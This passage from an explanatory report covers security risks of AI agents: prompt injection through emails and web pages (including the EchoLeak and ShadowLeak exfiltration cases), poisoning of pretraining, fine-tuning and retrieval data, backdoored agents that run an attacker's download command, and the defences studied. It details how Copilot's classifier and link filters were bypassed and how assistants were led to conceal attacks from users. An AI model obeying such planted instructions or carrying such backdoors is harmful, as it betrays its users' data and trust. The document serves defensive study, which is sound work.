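# Security risks of AI systems that take in more data and act on their own, and their effect on user trust

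## Why more data and more autonomy give attackers more to work with

AI security deals with attacks on systems built around machine-learning models, and with the harm people do using those systems. For a long time, most of these systems produced a score or a paragraph, and a person decided what to do with it. Products that run on language models now read a user's mail and files, keep notes between sessions, and increasingly send, buy and delete things without the user's confirmation. Reading more data gives attackers more places to plant malicious content, and that content can do more harm when the product acts on its own. User trust is a related subject with its own literature, because how much people trust a system doesn't always match how secure it is.

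### Models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that predicts which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next in a text, appends it and repeats. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Further training on smaller, better-chosen data makes the model answer questions and refuse certain requests. The weights then stay fixed during ordinary use.

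Such a model has no information about this morning's mail. Developers supply such information through retrieval, in which a search component finds relevant documents and the software adds their text to the model's input, next to the user's question. Developers can also connect the model to tools. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a request to fetch a web page, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the input for the next round of prediction. A system that repeats this loop for many rounds is called an agent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the term has no settled definition. The brief's working definition is a system that pursues a goal for its user and calls on outside tools to do so.

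A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can feed something into it or get something out. Misuse occurs when the person operating an AI system uses it to cause harm, as when a swindler has a chatbot write scam letters. In abuse, a third party turns someone else's system against its user or owner. For example, a swindler might hide an instruction in an email that makes the recipient's assistant forward the recipient's bank statements.

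### An email assistant in four stages

Consider an email assistant that at first only answers questions, such as how to decline an invitation politely. The only text it takes in comes from its user, so an outsider has to have got in earlier, by planting material in the data the model learned from. The worst result is bad advice on a screen, which the user may or may not follow. (The user can also try to talk the assistant out of its restrictions, but that is misuse.)

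Once the provider connects the assistant to the inbox, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model without breaking in. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites research showing that such text can produce false summaries, hide chosen sources and steer people to fraudulent sites (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The assistant's summary may leave out the landlord's warning or present a phishing link as a notice from the bank. Data may already leak at this stage. If the assistant's answers can contain images, a hostile email can tell it to write private text into the web address of an image on the attacker's server, which receives the text when the mail window loads the image.

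Assistants also store notes so that users don't have to repeat their preferences, and attackers can exploit this memory. One malicious email might get the assistant to record that invoices from a certain firm need no checking, and that note stays after the user deletes the email. An agent can carry a false premise forward indefinitely, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and act on it long after the source is gone. The harm is therefore lasting and its cause hard to trace.

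Finally, the assistant sends mail and pays bills. It now takes in text from payment services, payees' websites and anyone who replies to it, and any of the tools it uses may be compromised. An attack can now send money to the wrong account or send messages under the user's name. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that, once an assistant has read it, makes the assistant send similar emails to everyone in the contact list, so that the message spreads like a worm. A new permission also increases the harm that text the system has already taken in can do. The note about the trusted firm was a nuisance while the assistant could only summarise, but it became a way to steal money when the provider added payments, although the attacker did nothing new.

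In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, proposes judging the danger of a system with tools by the worst an attacker could do with direct control of them. By that measure, the question-answering assistant is nearly harmless, while the bill-paying one is about as dangerous as a stranger with the user's bank login, up to whatever limit the bank or the provider has set.

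### Commands and data arrive as one text

This matters because the assistant can't reliably tell its user's requests from a stranger's. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Nothing in the sequence reliably marks which tokens are commands and which are material to work on, so the model may follow a sentence in an email that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the attacker puts the instruction in content that the system reads while working for someone else.

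Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases, and careless sites used to paste visitors' text straight into a query, so the database would run any command a visitor typed. Parameterised queries prevent this because the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, as data the database never executes. Vassilev and colleagues treat the two flaws as similar. David C thinks the comparison is harmful because engineers who know that SQL injection can be prevented will expect the same of prompt injection. A language model has no equivalent way to separate commands from data. He argues that there may never be one, and that designers should assume an outsider can always manipulate the model into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

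Both agree about the flaw but disagree about what the analogy leads people to expect. David C has the stronger argument on that question, at least for models that work the way present ones do. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, mark off outside text or run a detector over it. Each of these makes a successful injection less likely, but none separates instructions from data the way a parameterised query does. The problem is also broad. OWASP, which catalogues software weaknesses, ties prompt injection to six of the ten categories on its list of risks for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

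### The lethal trifecta

Reading data and taking actions each create risks for an AI system, but doing both creates more risk than the two added together. In a well-known blog post, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

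A stranger can steal data through an AI assistant if the assistant holds private data, reads text from outside, and can send information out. If it cannot send anything out, a stranger may mislead it but cannot collect the data. If it holds nothing private, there is nothing worth stealing, and if it never reads outside text, the stranger has no way to give it instructions. When all three conditions are present, the theft needs only a single message. An email account alone provides all three, and Willison imagines an attack in which a friendly note asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails and then delete them.

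In the few weeks before he wrote, researchers had reported exploits against Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's chatbot and GitHub's connector for AI agents. He says vendors fixed almost all such cases promptly, usually by blocking the route attackers used to send data out. That is decent evidence for his analysis, because removing one ingredient stopped the theft even though the model was still as easy to mislead. But these fixes don't protect users who combine tools themselves. A user who connects a mail tool from one company to a browsing tool from another can recreate the trifecta without any vendor noticing. Meta has since turned the idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two.

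The trifecta describes only the theft of data, though people sometimes treat it as a complete test of safety. An agent that lacks one of the ingredients can still do a good deal of harm if its permissions are broad and nobody checks what it does. For example, it could pay a forged invoice without access to any secrets, or wipe an inbox without a channel to the outside. Such checks may well become rarer. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode", in which its coding agent Claude Code proceeds without asking at every step, the default on several paid plans.

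### How small chances add up

If no defence brings the odds of an injection to zero, the number of attempts matters. Let *p* be the chance that one hostile encounter succeeds, and let *n* be the number of hostile encounters. The chance that a single one fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this comes to 63%. If *p* drops to 0.1%, the result falls to about 10%, but it returns to 63% if *n* rises to 1,000. For small *p*, the result depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *n*, so an assistant that is ten times harder to fool but meets ten times as much hostile text is about as likely as before to be fooled at least once.

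This is why Willison dismisses filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. If every attack that gets past such a filter succeeds, an attacker needs 14 tries for a better-than-even chance. Here *n* counts only hostile encounters. Most mail is harmless, and an ordinary person might take years to receive a hundred hostile messages aimed at an AI assistant. An agent that opens hundreds of web pages a day for a well-known company may reach a hundred hostile encounters much sooner.

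The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same throughout. Real attackers break these assumptions in ways that can make the result too low or too high. NIST observes that adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. As they learn, the fiftieth attempt may become far more likely to succeed than the first, so using the success rate of first attempts would make the result too low.

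When attempts resemble one another, an estimate that treats them as independent comes out too high. If the model has learned to ignore a certain wording, sending it again will mostly fail too. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested attempts to hijack agents. When they repeated the attacks multiple times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to an account by the software company Weights & Biases. If every try had carried an independent 57% chance, two tries would have reached 82% and five would have reached 98%. Most likely, some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did, so repetition helped only with the ones in between. The success rate after repeated tries was still clearly higher than a single test suggested, so anyone quoting a success rate ought to say how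 many tries it allows.

Users' risks are also linked. Millions of people may use the same assistant, and some attacks transfer from one model to another, so one successful message can work on a great many inboxes on the same day. The formula describes a single user's risk and doesn't account for many users being compromised at once.

### What attackers are after

NIST's taxonomy, which carries the document number AI 100-2, sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. The 2025 edition has four:

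| Goal | What the attacker tries to do | With the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Keep others from getting timely, consistent use of the system | An email sets the assistant a long, pointless task before every answer |
| Integrity violation | Make the system work against its purpose and for the attacker's | The summary leaves out the landlord's warning |
| Privacy compromise | Get at restricted information that the system holds or can reach | The assistant forwards bank statements to a stranger |
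| Misuse enablement | Get round technical restrictions that the owner has put on the system's use | A user tricks the assistant into writing a phishing campaign |

Integrity violations are the most directly relevant to trust. Vassilev and colleagues remark that attackers can exploit users' reliance on a system for research or office work. The false summary is an example, because it harms only someone who believes it.

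The taxonomy also lists what an attacker must control for each type of attack. An attacker who controls training data can poison it, and one who controls the model itself can tamper with its weights. Query access, the ability to type something in, is enough to try to get round restrictions. Control of a resource that the system will later read allows indirect prompt injection. In the email example, a stranger can gain this kind of control by sending a message, without breaking into anything.

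The fourth goal has changed since the previous edition, which is numbered 2023 but was published in January 2024. NIST (2024) called it "abuse violations", in which an attacker repurposes a system's intended use for their own ends. This covered users who generate hate speech or malicious code, and third parties who use indirect prompt injection to commit fraud, spread malware or manipulate what people read. The 2025 edition narrows the category to getting around the owner's restrictions. Its chapter on indirect prompt injection discusses only the other goals, and cases such as false summaries and self-spreading emails now count as attacks on integrity.

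The change is mostly for the better, because the old category combined harms to two different groups. The victim of misuse is usually someone outside the conversation, while the victim of abuse is usually the system's own user. But "misuse enablement" is narrower than misuse. A swindler who runs an unrestricted model on his own computer has no safeguards to circumvent, so his scam letters fall outside the category, however much harm they do. A document from 2024 may use "abuse" to mean either the swindler's scams or the hijacking of an assistant, so readers need to check which is meant.

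### The same abilities help defenders

More data and more autonomy also help defenders who use AI. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that defenders use AI tools to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in agents that scan for vulnerabilities, detect threats and trace the cause of a failure. An agent can go through far more of a large company's logs than a human analyst, who can read only a small fraction of them.

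Repeated attempts can also help the defender. An attacker who has to refine an injection leaves traces, and David C advises logging failed tool calls for that reason. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the campaign. The attacker then succeeds before the alarm goes off only about one time in six. A detector that misses 95% of individual tries can therefore be worth having if someone acts on its alarms.

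Attackers can get around this by practising on another model. Some attacks carry over between models, so attackers can rehearse on one whose weights are public, without setting off any alarms, and then send the real target a message that already works. A defensive agent that reads every message in a company also reads the hostile ones, so it has the same weakness as the assistant it guards. If it holds the credentials to lock accounts or change settings, its permissions are also more valuable to an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors built on language models can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

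## Poisoning the data that models learn from

Data poisoning means planting material in the data a system learns from or stores, so that the system later misbehaves. AI assistants are exposed to it because developers train them on an enormous number of pages that strangers wrote. Attackers can also poison the files and notes that a finished system consults, without touching its training. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are bad behaviours learned from poisoned data that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

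### From planted document to backdoor

In pretraining, the long first phase of training on web text, software adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of documents to make the model more likely to predict each next token in those documents. It applies the same rule to every document, without checking whether the text is true or who wrote it.

Suppose an attacker publishes many pages, each with a few normal sentences, then the trigger, then random words. When one of these pages appears in a training batch, the update makes random words slightly more probable after the trigger. Each update has very little effect, but the effects add up because nonsense follows the trigger on every page, while the openings and the nonsense itself vary. Ordinary documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to counteract this. By the end of training, the model continues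 normal text normally but produces nonsense whenever the trigger appears.

The developer then releases the model, and the attacker only has to get the trigger into someone's input.

### Getting text into a training set

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduces two cheap ways for an outsider to do it.

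One attack targets large image collections. Many of these are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and redistributing the images would be expensive or legally awkward. Each team that uses a list downloads the images itself, sometimes years later. By then some domain registrations have lapsed, and anyone who buys one of those domains can choose which images the team receives from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

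They also tested whether so little poison would affect a model by replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images (0.00025% of the total) on their own machines and training an image model on the result. The attack succeeded in 60% of cases when the aim was to make the model mislabel a chosen picture, and in more than 90% when the aim was to get a chosen picture flagged as unsafe for work.

The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. The snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict when it would reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and make a malicious edit just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it soon afterwards. From the edit logs, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison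 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Across the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2%. They made no edits, and they concede that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. They also checked two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used the domain trick, and found none.

Most pretraining text doesn't come from Wikipedia, though. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in several open training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their saved copies they replaced the real comments with poisoned ones, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters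 behind an open dataset called Dolma 3. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the filters:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for a program that posts comments automatically. By the same figures, an attacker who skips pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300 postings. A real campaign would probably need more, because sites may block bots in ways that a saved page doesn't show. According to the same analysis, online adverts wouldn't work because the crawlers don't save their text.

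### The 250-document result

The target of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight pairings of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the dataset for each pairing, which gave 24 configurations, and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

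Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents randomly through the training data. The backdoor was meant to cause a denial of service, making the model useless whenever the trigger appears.

To see whether it worked, they measured perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th of *N* tokens, given the tokens before it, then

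perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and extremely high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text was visibly incoherent.

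The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it failed with 100. The threshold for this backdoor is therefore between 100 and 250 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and still learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents.

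Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of this length. An attack on that scale would be difficult, and harder still as datasets grew, whereas an attacker could write 250 web pages in an afternoon with a script.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

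The percentage of training data that is poisoned matters little because clean text mostly doesn't cancel out the poison, probably because it almost never contains the trigger. More text without the trigger doesn't teach the model what should follow it. Later updates can still weaken the association as a side effect, but Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra dilution.

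When the researchers packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that success depends on the number of separate weight updates that include poisoned samples. A real attacker's pages would be scattered across training anyway, so this is unlikely to hinder an attack.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays about the same as models grow. They conclude that poisoning becomes easier, because the places to plant text multiply. That conclusion goes slightly beyond what they measured, since whether the attacker's job gets easier depends on where the additional data comes from. Crawling more of the open web gives the attacker more openings, but adding licensed books doesn't.

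The pattern also held for behaviours other than gibberish. The researchers took Pythia, a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on data that included poisoned text, which switched from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The share of triggered outputs that switched language depended almost entirely on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. The model seldom switched without the trigger, even when the researchers used a similar-looking phrase instead.

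Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the smaller round of training that follows pretraining. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger words followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000. In a similar test of the German backdoor on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. Fine-tuning data is harder for an attacker to reach because companies usually assemble it privately, but Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply it and that someone could infiltrate those contractors.

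### From gibberish to harmful commands

A model that produces gibberish in response to a secret string is a nuisance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that it doesn't prove anyone could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model with so few documents. Souly and colleagues, who produced the result, also left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, and whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the further training that a commercial model goes through.

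A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using three stages of post-training on clean data. The model first imitated good examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised tasks whose results software could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

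Earlier attacks had planted fake chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the bad behaviour. Hu and colleagues instead planted documents such as changelogs and forum answers, which mentioned in passing, as a fact, that the trigger calls for the command. They also replaced the usual rare string with an ordinary trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could already exist on a computer at Anthropic, so the attacker wouldn't have to deliver a trigger.

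Here are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model after all post-training. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 tries produces the command.

| Poison (0.1% of tokens) | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Documents stating the rule as fact | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| Fake chat transcripts | 3.2% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites the pattern from the transcripts by teaching the model a new way to reply, but doesn't correct a false belief about what a situation requires. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the numbers. Measuring the attack over 32 tries makes it look stronger than a single try would, but is reasonable for an agent that many people use all day. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean models on tests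 of ability.

The 92.7% success rate required about 500,000 short poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single run with the rare trigger, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. A few thousand documents did leave some trace of the backdoor, but the evidence falls well short of showing that 250 documents can make any model do anything. Hu and colleagues did not test the far more effective file-path trigger at low doses, and all three of their models are small. With the same data, success with that trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew, which gives little reason to expect frontier models to be immune.

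### How long poison lasts

The studies disagree about how well later training removes poison:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German (Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters) | At least 1,700 further steps of pretraining | Success rate fell slowly |
| Souly and colleagues | Same | 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers | Success rate near zero |
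| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 100 such examples | Success rate below 30% |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's command (4 billion parameters, file-path trigger) | Preference training and task practice, after the imitation stage | 92.0% of prompts before, 92.7% after |
| Graf and colleagues | Favouring one brand over its rival (1.3 billion parameters) | General instruction training | Shift in preference fell from 19.0 points to 2.6 |

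Souly and colleagues nearly removed the German backdoor in some cases with a small amount of training, but they knew what the backdoor did, so they could write examples that taught the exact opposite behaviour. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no reason to include such examples, and the general-purpose post-training that Hu and colleagues used had no effect on their strongest backdoor.

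The brand preference faded without targeted training, but this was a different kind of poisoning, in which Graf and colleagues planted comments praising, for example, Citroën over Renault, with no trigger. It isn't clear why the preference faded so much. The effect of model size is also unclear. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models retained less of the shift after instruction training, about 40% at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 1.3 billion, whereas the backdoors of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with size. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which larger models retained backdoors better, but those researchers had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning. The experiments are too few, and the behaviours they test too different, to support a general rule yet.

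### Medical misinformation

An attacker who wants a model to be wrong for everybody doesn't need a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this kind of attack by planting false medical claims in The Pile, a widely used open dataset. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8% when the researchers tried to elicit them. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

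The 4.8% increase is modest, and it came from prompts designed to draw out bad answers. The unchanged benchmark scores are more worrying, because a hospital that chooses a model by its scores would have no warning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, another review, concludes that benchmarks can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe. It also considers hostile text in the documents a system reads to be often the more pressing risk for tools already in use.

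Alber and colleagues also counted how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Common conditions such as depression and stroke appear most often, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest terms. If poisoning works best on topics with little clean text, as the backdoor experiments suggest, obscure drugs would be an attractive target. Training data can also be poisoned by accident, because plenty of people post bad medical advice in good faith. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

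### Records of where data came from

Checking each image against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, completely defends against the expired-domain attack. The dataset's maintainer publishes the hashes, and the downloader recomputes them and discards any image that doesn't match. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers.

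Websites also resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original fingerprints. A strict check would throw away the other 1.8 million. Looser fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but attackers can craft pictures that pass the check.

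For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimated that moderators would catch 90% of vandalism within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. The delay wouldn't help with a malicious edit that looks fine to a human reader.

Neither method helps much with the open web, where a page may contain poisoned data from the day it goes up and nobody has a trustworthy original. Graf and colleagues suggest recording which parts of a page came from visitors, so that developers can remove comments or give less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in. They haven't tested this, and developers would also lose a good deal of useful discussion.

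### Filtering and rewriting

Developers already filter web text heavily, but the filters in the comment experiment had no particular ability to recognise an attack. They rejected about 94% of the pages with poisoned comments that reached them, but also about 93% of the pages with the original comments, so they were throwing out pages with comments in general.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from unnatural-looking poison, including the denial-of-service kind, so it would probably have defeated the 250-document attack in its original form. But about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning, presumably because a good paraphrase preserves what a text says.

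If a filter built to detect poisoned documents catches 90% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can plant 2,500. Where the required number stays constant, a filter has to be close to perfect to do much more than increase the attacker's workload.

It is also unclear what such a filter should look for. The forum answers and changelogs in Hu and colleagues' work contain no strange strings or chat transcripts. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a fine-tuning attack in which the poisoned examples pair a trigger with only the word "Sure". The resulting model complies with harmful requests, though a reviewer would find no harmful text in the data. Souly and colleagues also mention work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned an attacker's chosen response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

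Alber and colleagues filter a model's output rather than its training data. Their software compares the model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The check doesn't depend on how a falsehood got into the model, but it requires an existing database of the field's facts, which few subjects outside medicine have.

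### Searching for the trigger

A developer could also take the finished model and look for inputs that make it misbehave. Trying every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 million billion sequences of just three tokens. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts. Souly and colleagues list several, such as training another model to generate likely triggers, or finding suspicious units inside the network and working backwards to the text that activates them. They tested none of these, and at least one was built for programs that sort text into categories, which are much simpler than an assistant that can write anything.

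Hu and colleagues also mention software that screens incoming text for anomalies, but warn that it raises false alarms because real text is full of oddities. Such software might catch a string of rare symbols, but it is unlikely to catch a file path with a company's name in it, and blocking every such path would make the agent useless to the company. Hu and colleagues would therefore rather put the main check on the agent's commands just before it runs them, since the backdoor has to produce the same suspicious download whatever triggers it.

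## Attacks through content that a working system reads, stores or loads

An attacker who poisons a training set may have to wait months for the developer to release the model, and filters may remove the planted text before training. An attacker can instead target a product already in use by hiding something in an email or web page that it will read, in the documents and notes that it keeps, or in the tools that its users install. These attacks work through the text in the model's input or, with some tools, through ordinary program code.

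### Hidden instructions in emails and web pages

Kai Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), where they used hidden text on a web page to make Bing's chatbot ignore its operator's rules. The attacker has to put text where the model will read it but a person won't notice it. Common methods are to shrink the text to a single pixel or make it almost transparent, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Some attackers put it in comments or metadata that browsers don't display. These methods work because software often passes a page's text to the model without its layout. An agent that works from screenshots would miss a one-pixel sentence, so an attacker targeting one has to keep the instructions visible and make them look like part of the page.

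The security company Aim Security found the best-documented case, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Reddy and Gujral (2025) retell the attack in *EchoLeak*, based on Aim's published account. The attacker has no account at the company and can't type into Copilot, but can email an employee.

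Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming text to catch instructions aimed at Copilot. Aim's researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to its human recipient. The attack took effect only when the recipient asked Copilot a question and its search component selected the email as relevant. The software then placed the email in the model's input alongside the company's internal documents, and the model treated the request as an instruction.

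The request was for Copilot to write the most sensitive details in its input into a web address in its answer. Copilot's filter removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only the usual link notation, and the researchers used another. At this stage the employee would still have had to click the link.

To avoid the need for a click, the researchers replaced the link with an image, which the chat window loads automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved servers, but one of these, belonging to its chat product Teams, would fetch any outside address on request. The chat window therefore contacted the Teams server, which contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen text. The employee saw at most a broken image. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer did not reveal the attack.

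Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and customers did not have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Only researchers are known to have carried out the attack, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in describing EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. It does show that data could be stolen from a widely used product with several safeguards switched on.

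Only the first of those safeguards dealt with the model. The link filter and the list of approved servers are ordinary web security, and both failed in ordinary ways that engineers know how to fix. But Copilot combined the three ingredients of the lethal trifecta, and an attacker can still look for another way to send data out after one is blocked.

ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration from the same year, extracted data by a different route. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which browses the web on its own and can be connected to a user's Gmail account. An email with visually hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive material in the inbox and then visit a web address containing it. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the user's browser or the employer's network, and monitoring software in either place could have missed it. The researchers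 reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Nobody has identified any victims.

### Poisoned document collections

Many companies let a model answer questions from a collection of documents, such as a staff wiki or product manuals. An attacker who can add to the collection can change the answers by adding false statements, without giving the model any instructions.

The search component usually works by turning each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores every document *t* against the question *q*, often with

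score(*q*, *t*) = Σ *E*(*q*)ᵢ × *E*(*t*)ᵢ

where *E*(*q*)ᵢ is the *i*-th number in the question's embedding. The software passes the few documents with the highest scores to the model and ignores the rest.

A planted passage has to score highly in the search for the question and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Wei Zou and colleagues (2024) wrote a separate piece of text for each job and joined the two. The first piece could be the question itself, because it closely matches what the system is searching for. The second was a short passage, written by a language model, that stated the false answer as fact. With five such passages per question in a collection of millions of texts, the system gave the attacker's answer to about 90% of the targeted questions.

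One of their collections held roughly 2.7 million texts, so five planted texts made up about 0.0002% of it. As with pretraining, the percentage hardly matters, but here that is because the other documents are irrelevant as long as they score lower than the planted ones, so adding a million pages on other subjects would not protect the answer.

The setting favoured the attacker, though. The search component passed on five documents, so five planted passages could fill every place, and the attack weakened when the system retrieved more documents than the attacker had planted. Zou and colleagues also knew the questions beforehand. A real attacker would have to guess them, although many are easy to guess ("what is the bank account for refunds?"), and embedding search can still match a question that is worded somewhat differently. The attacker also needs a way to add documents, which is trivial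 for a public wiki but harder for an internal collection, unless it automatically takes in customers' emails or support tickets.

This kind of poisoning is much easier to undo, because deleting the false passage keeps it out of the next answer without retraining the model. The passage is hard to find, however, because one that gives the wrong account number contains nothing that looks like an attack.

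### Why a planted memory outlives the session

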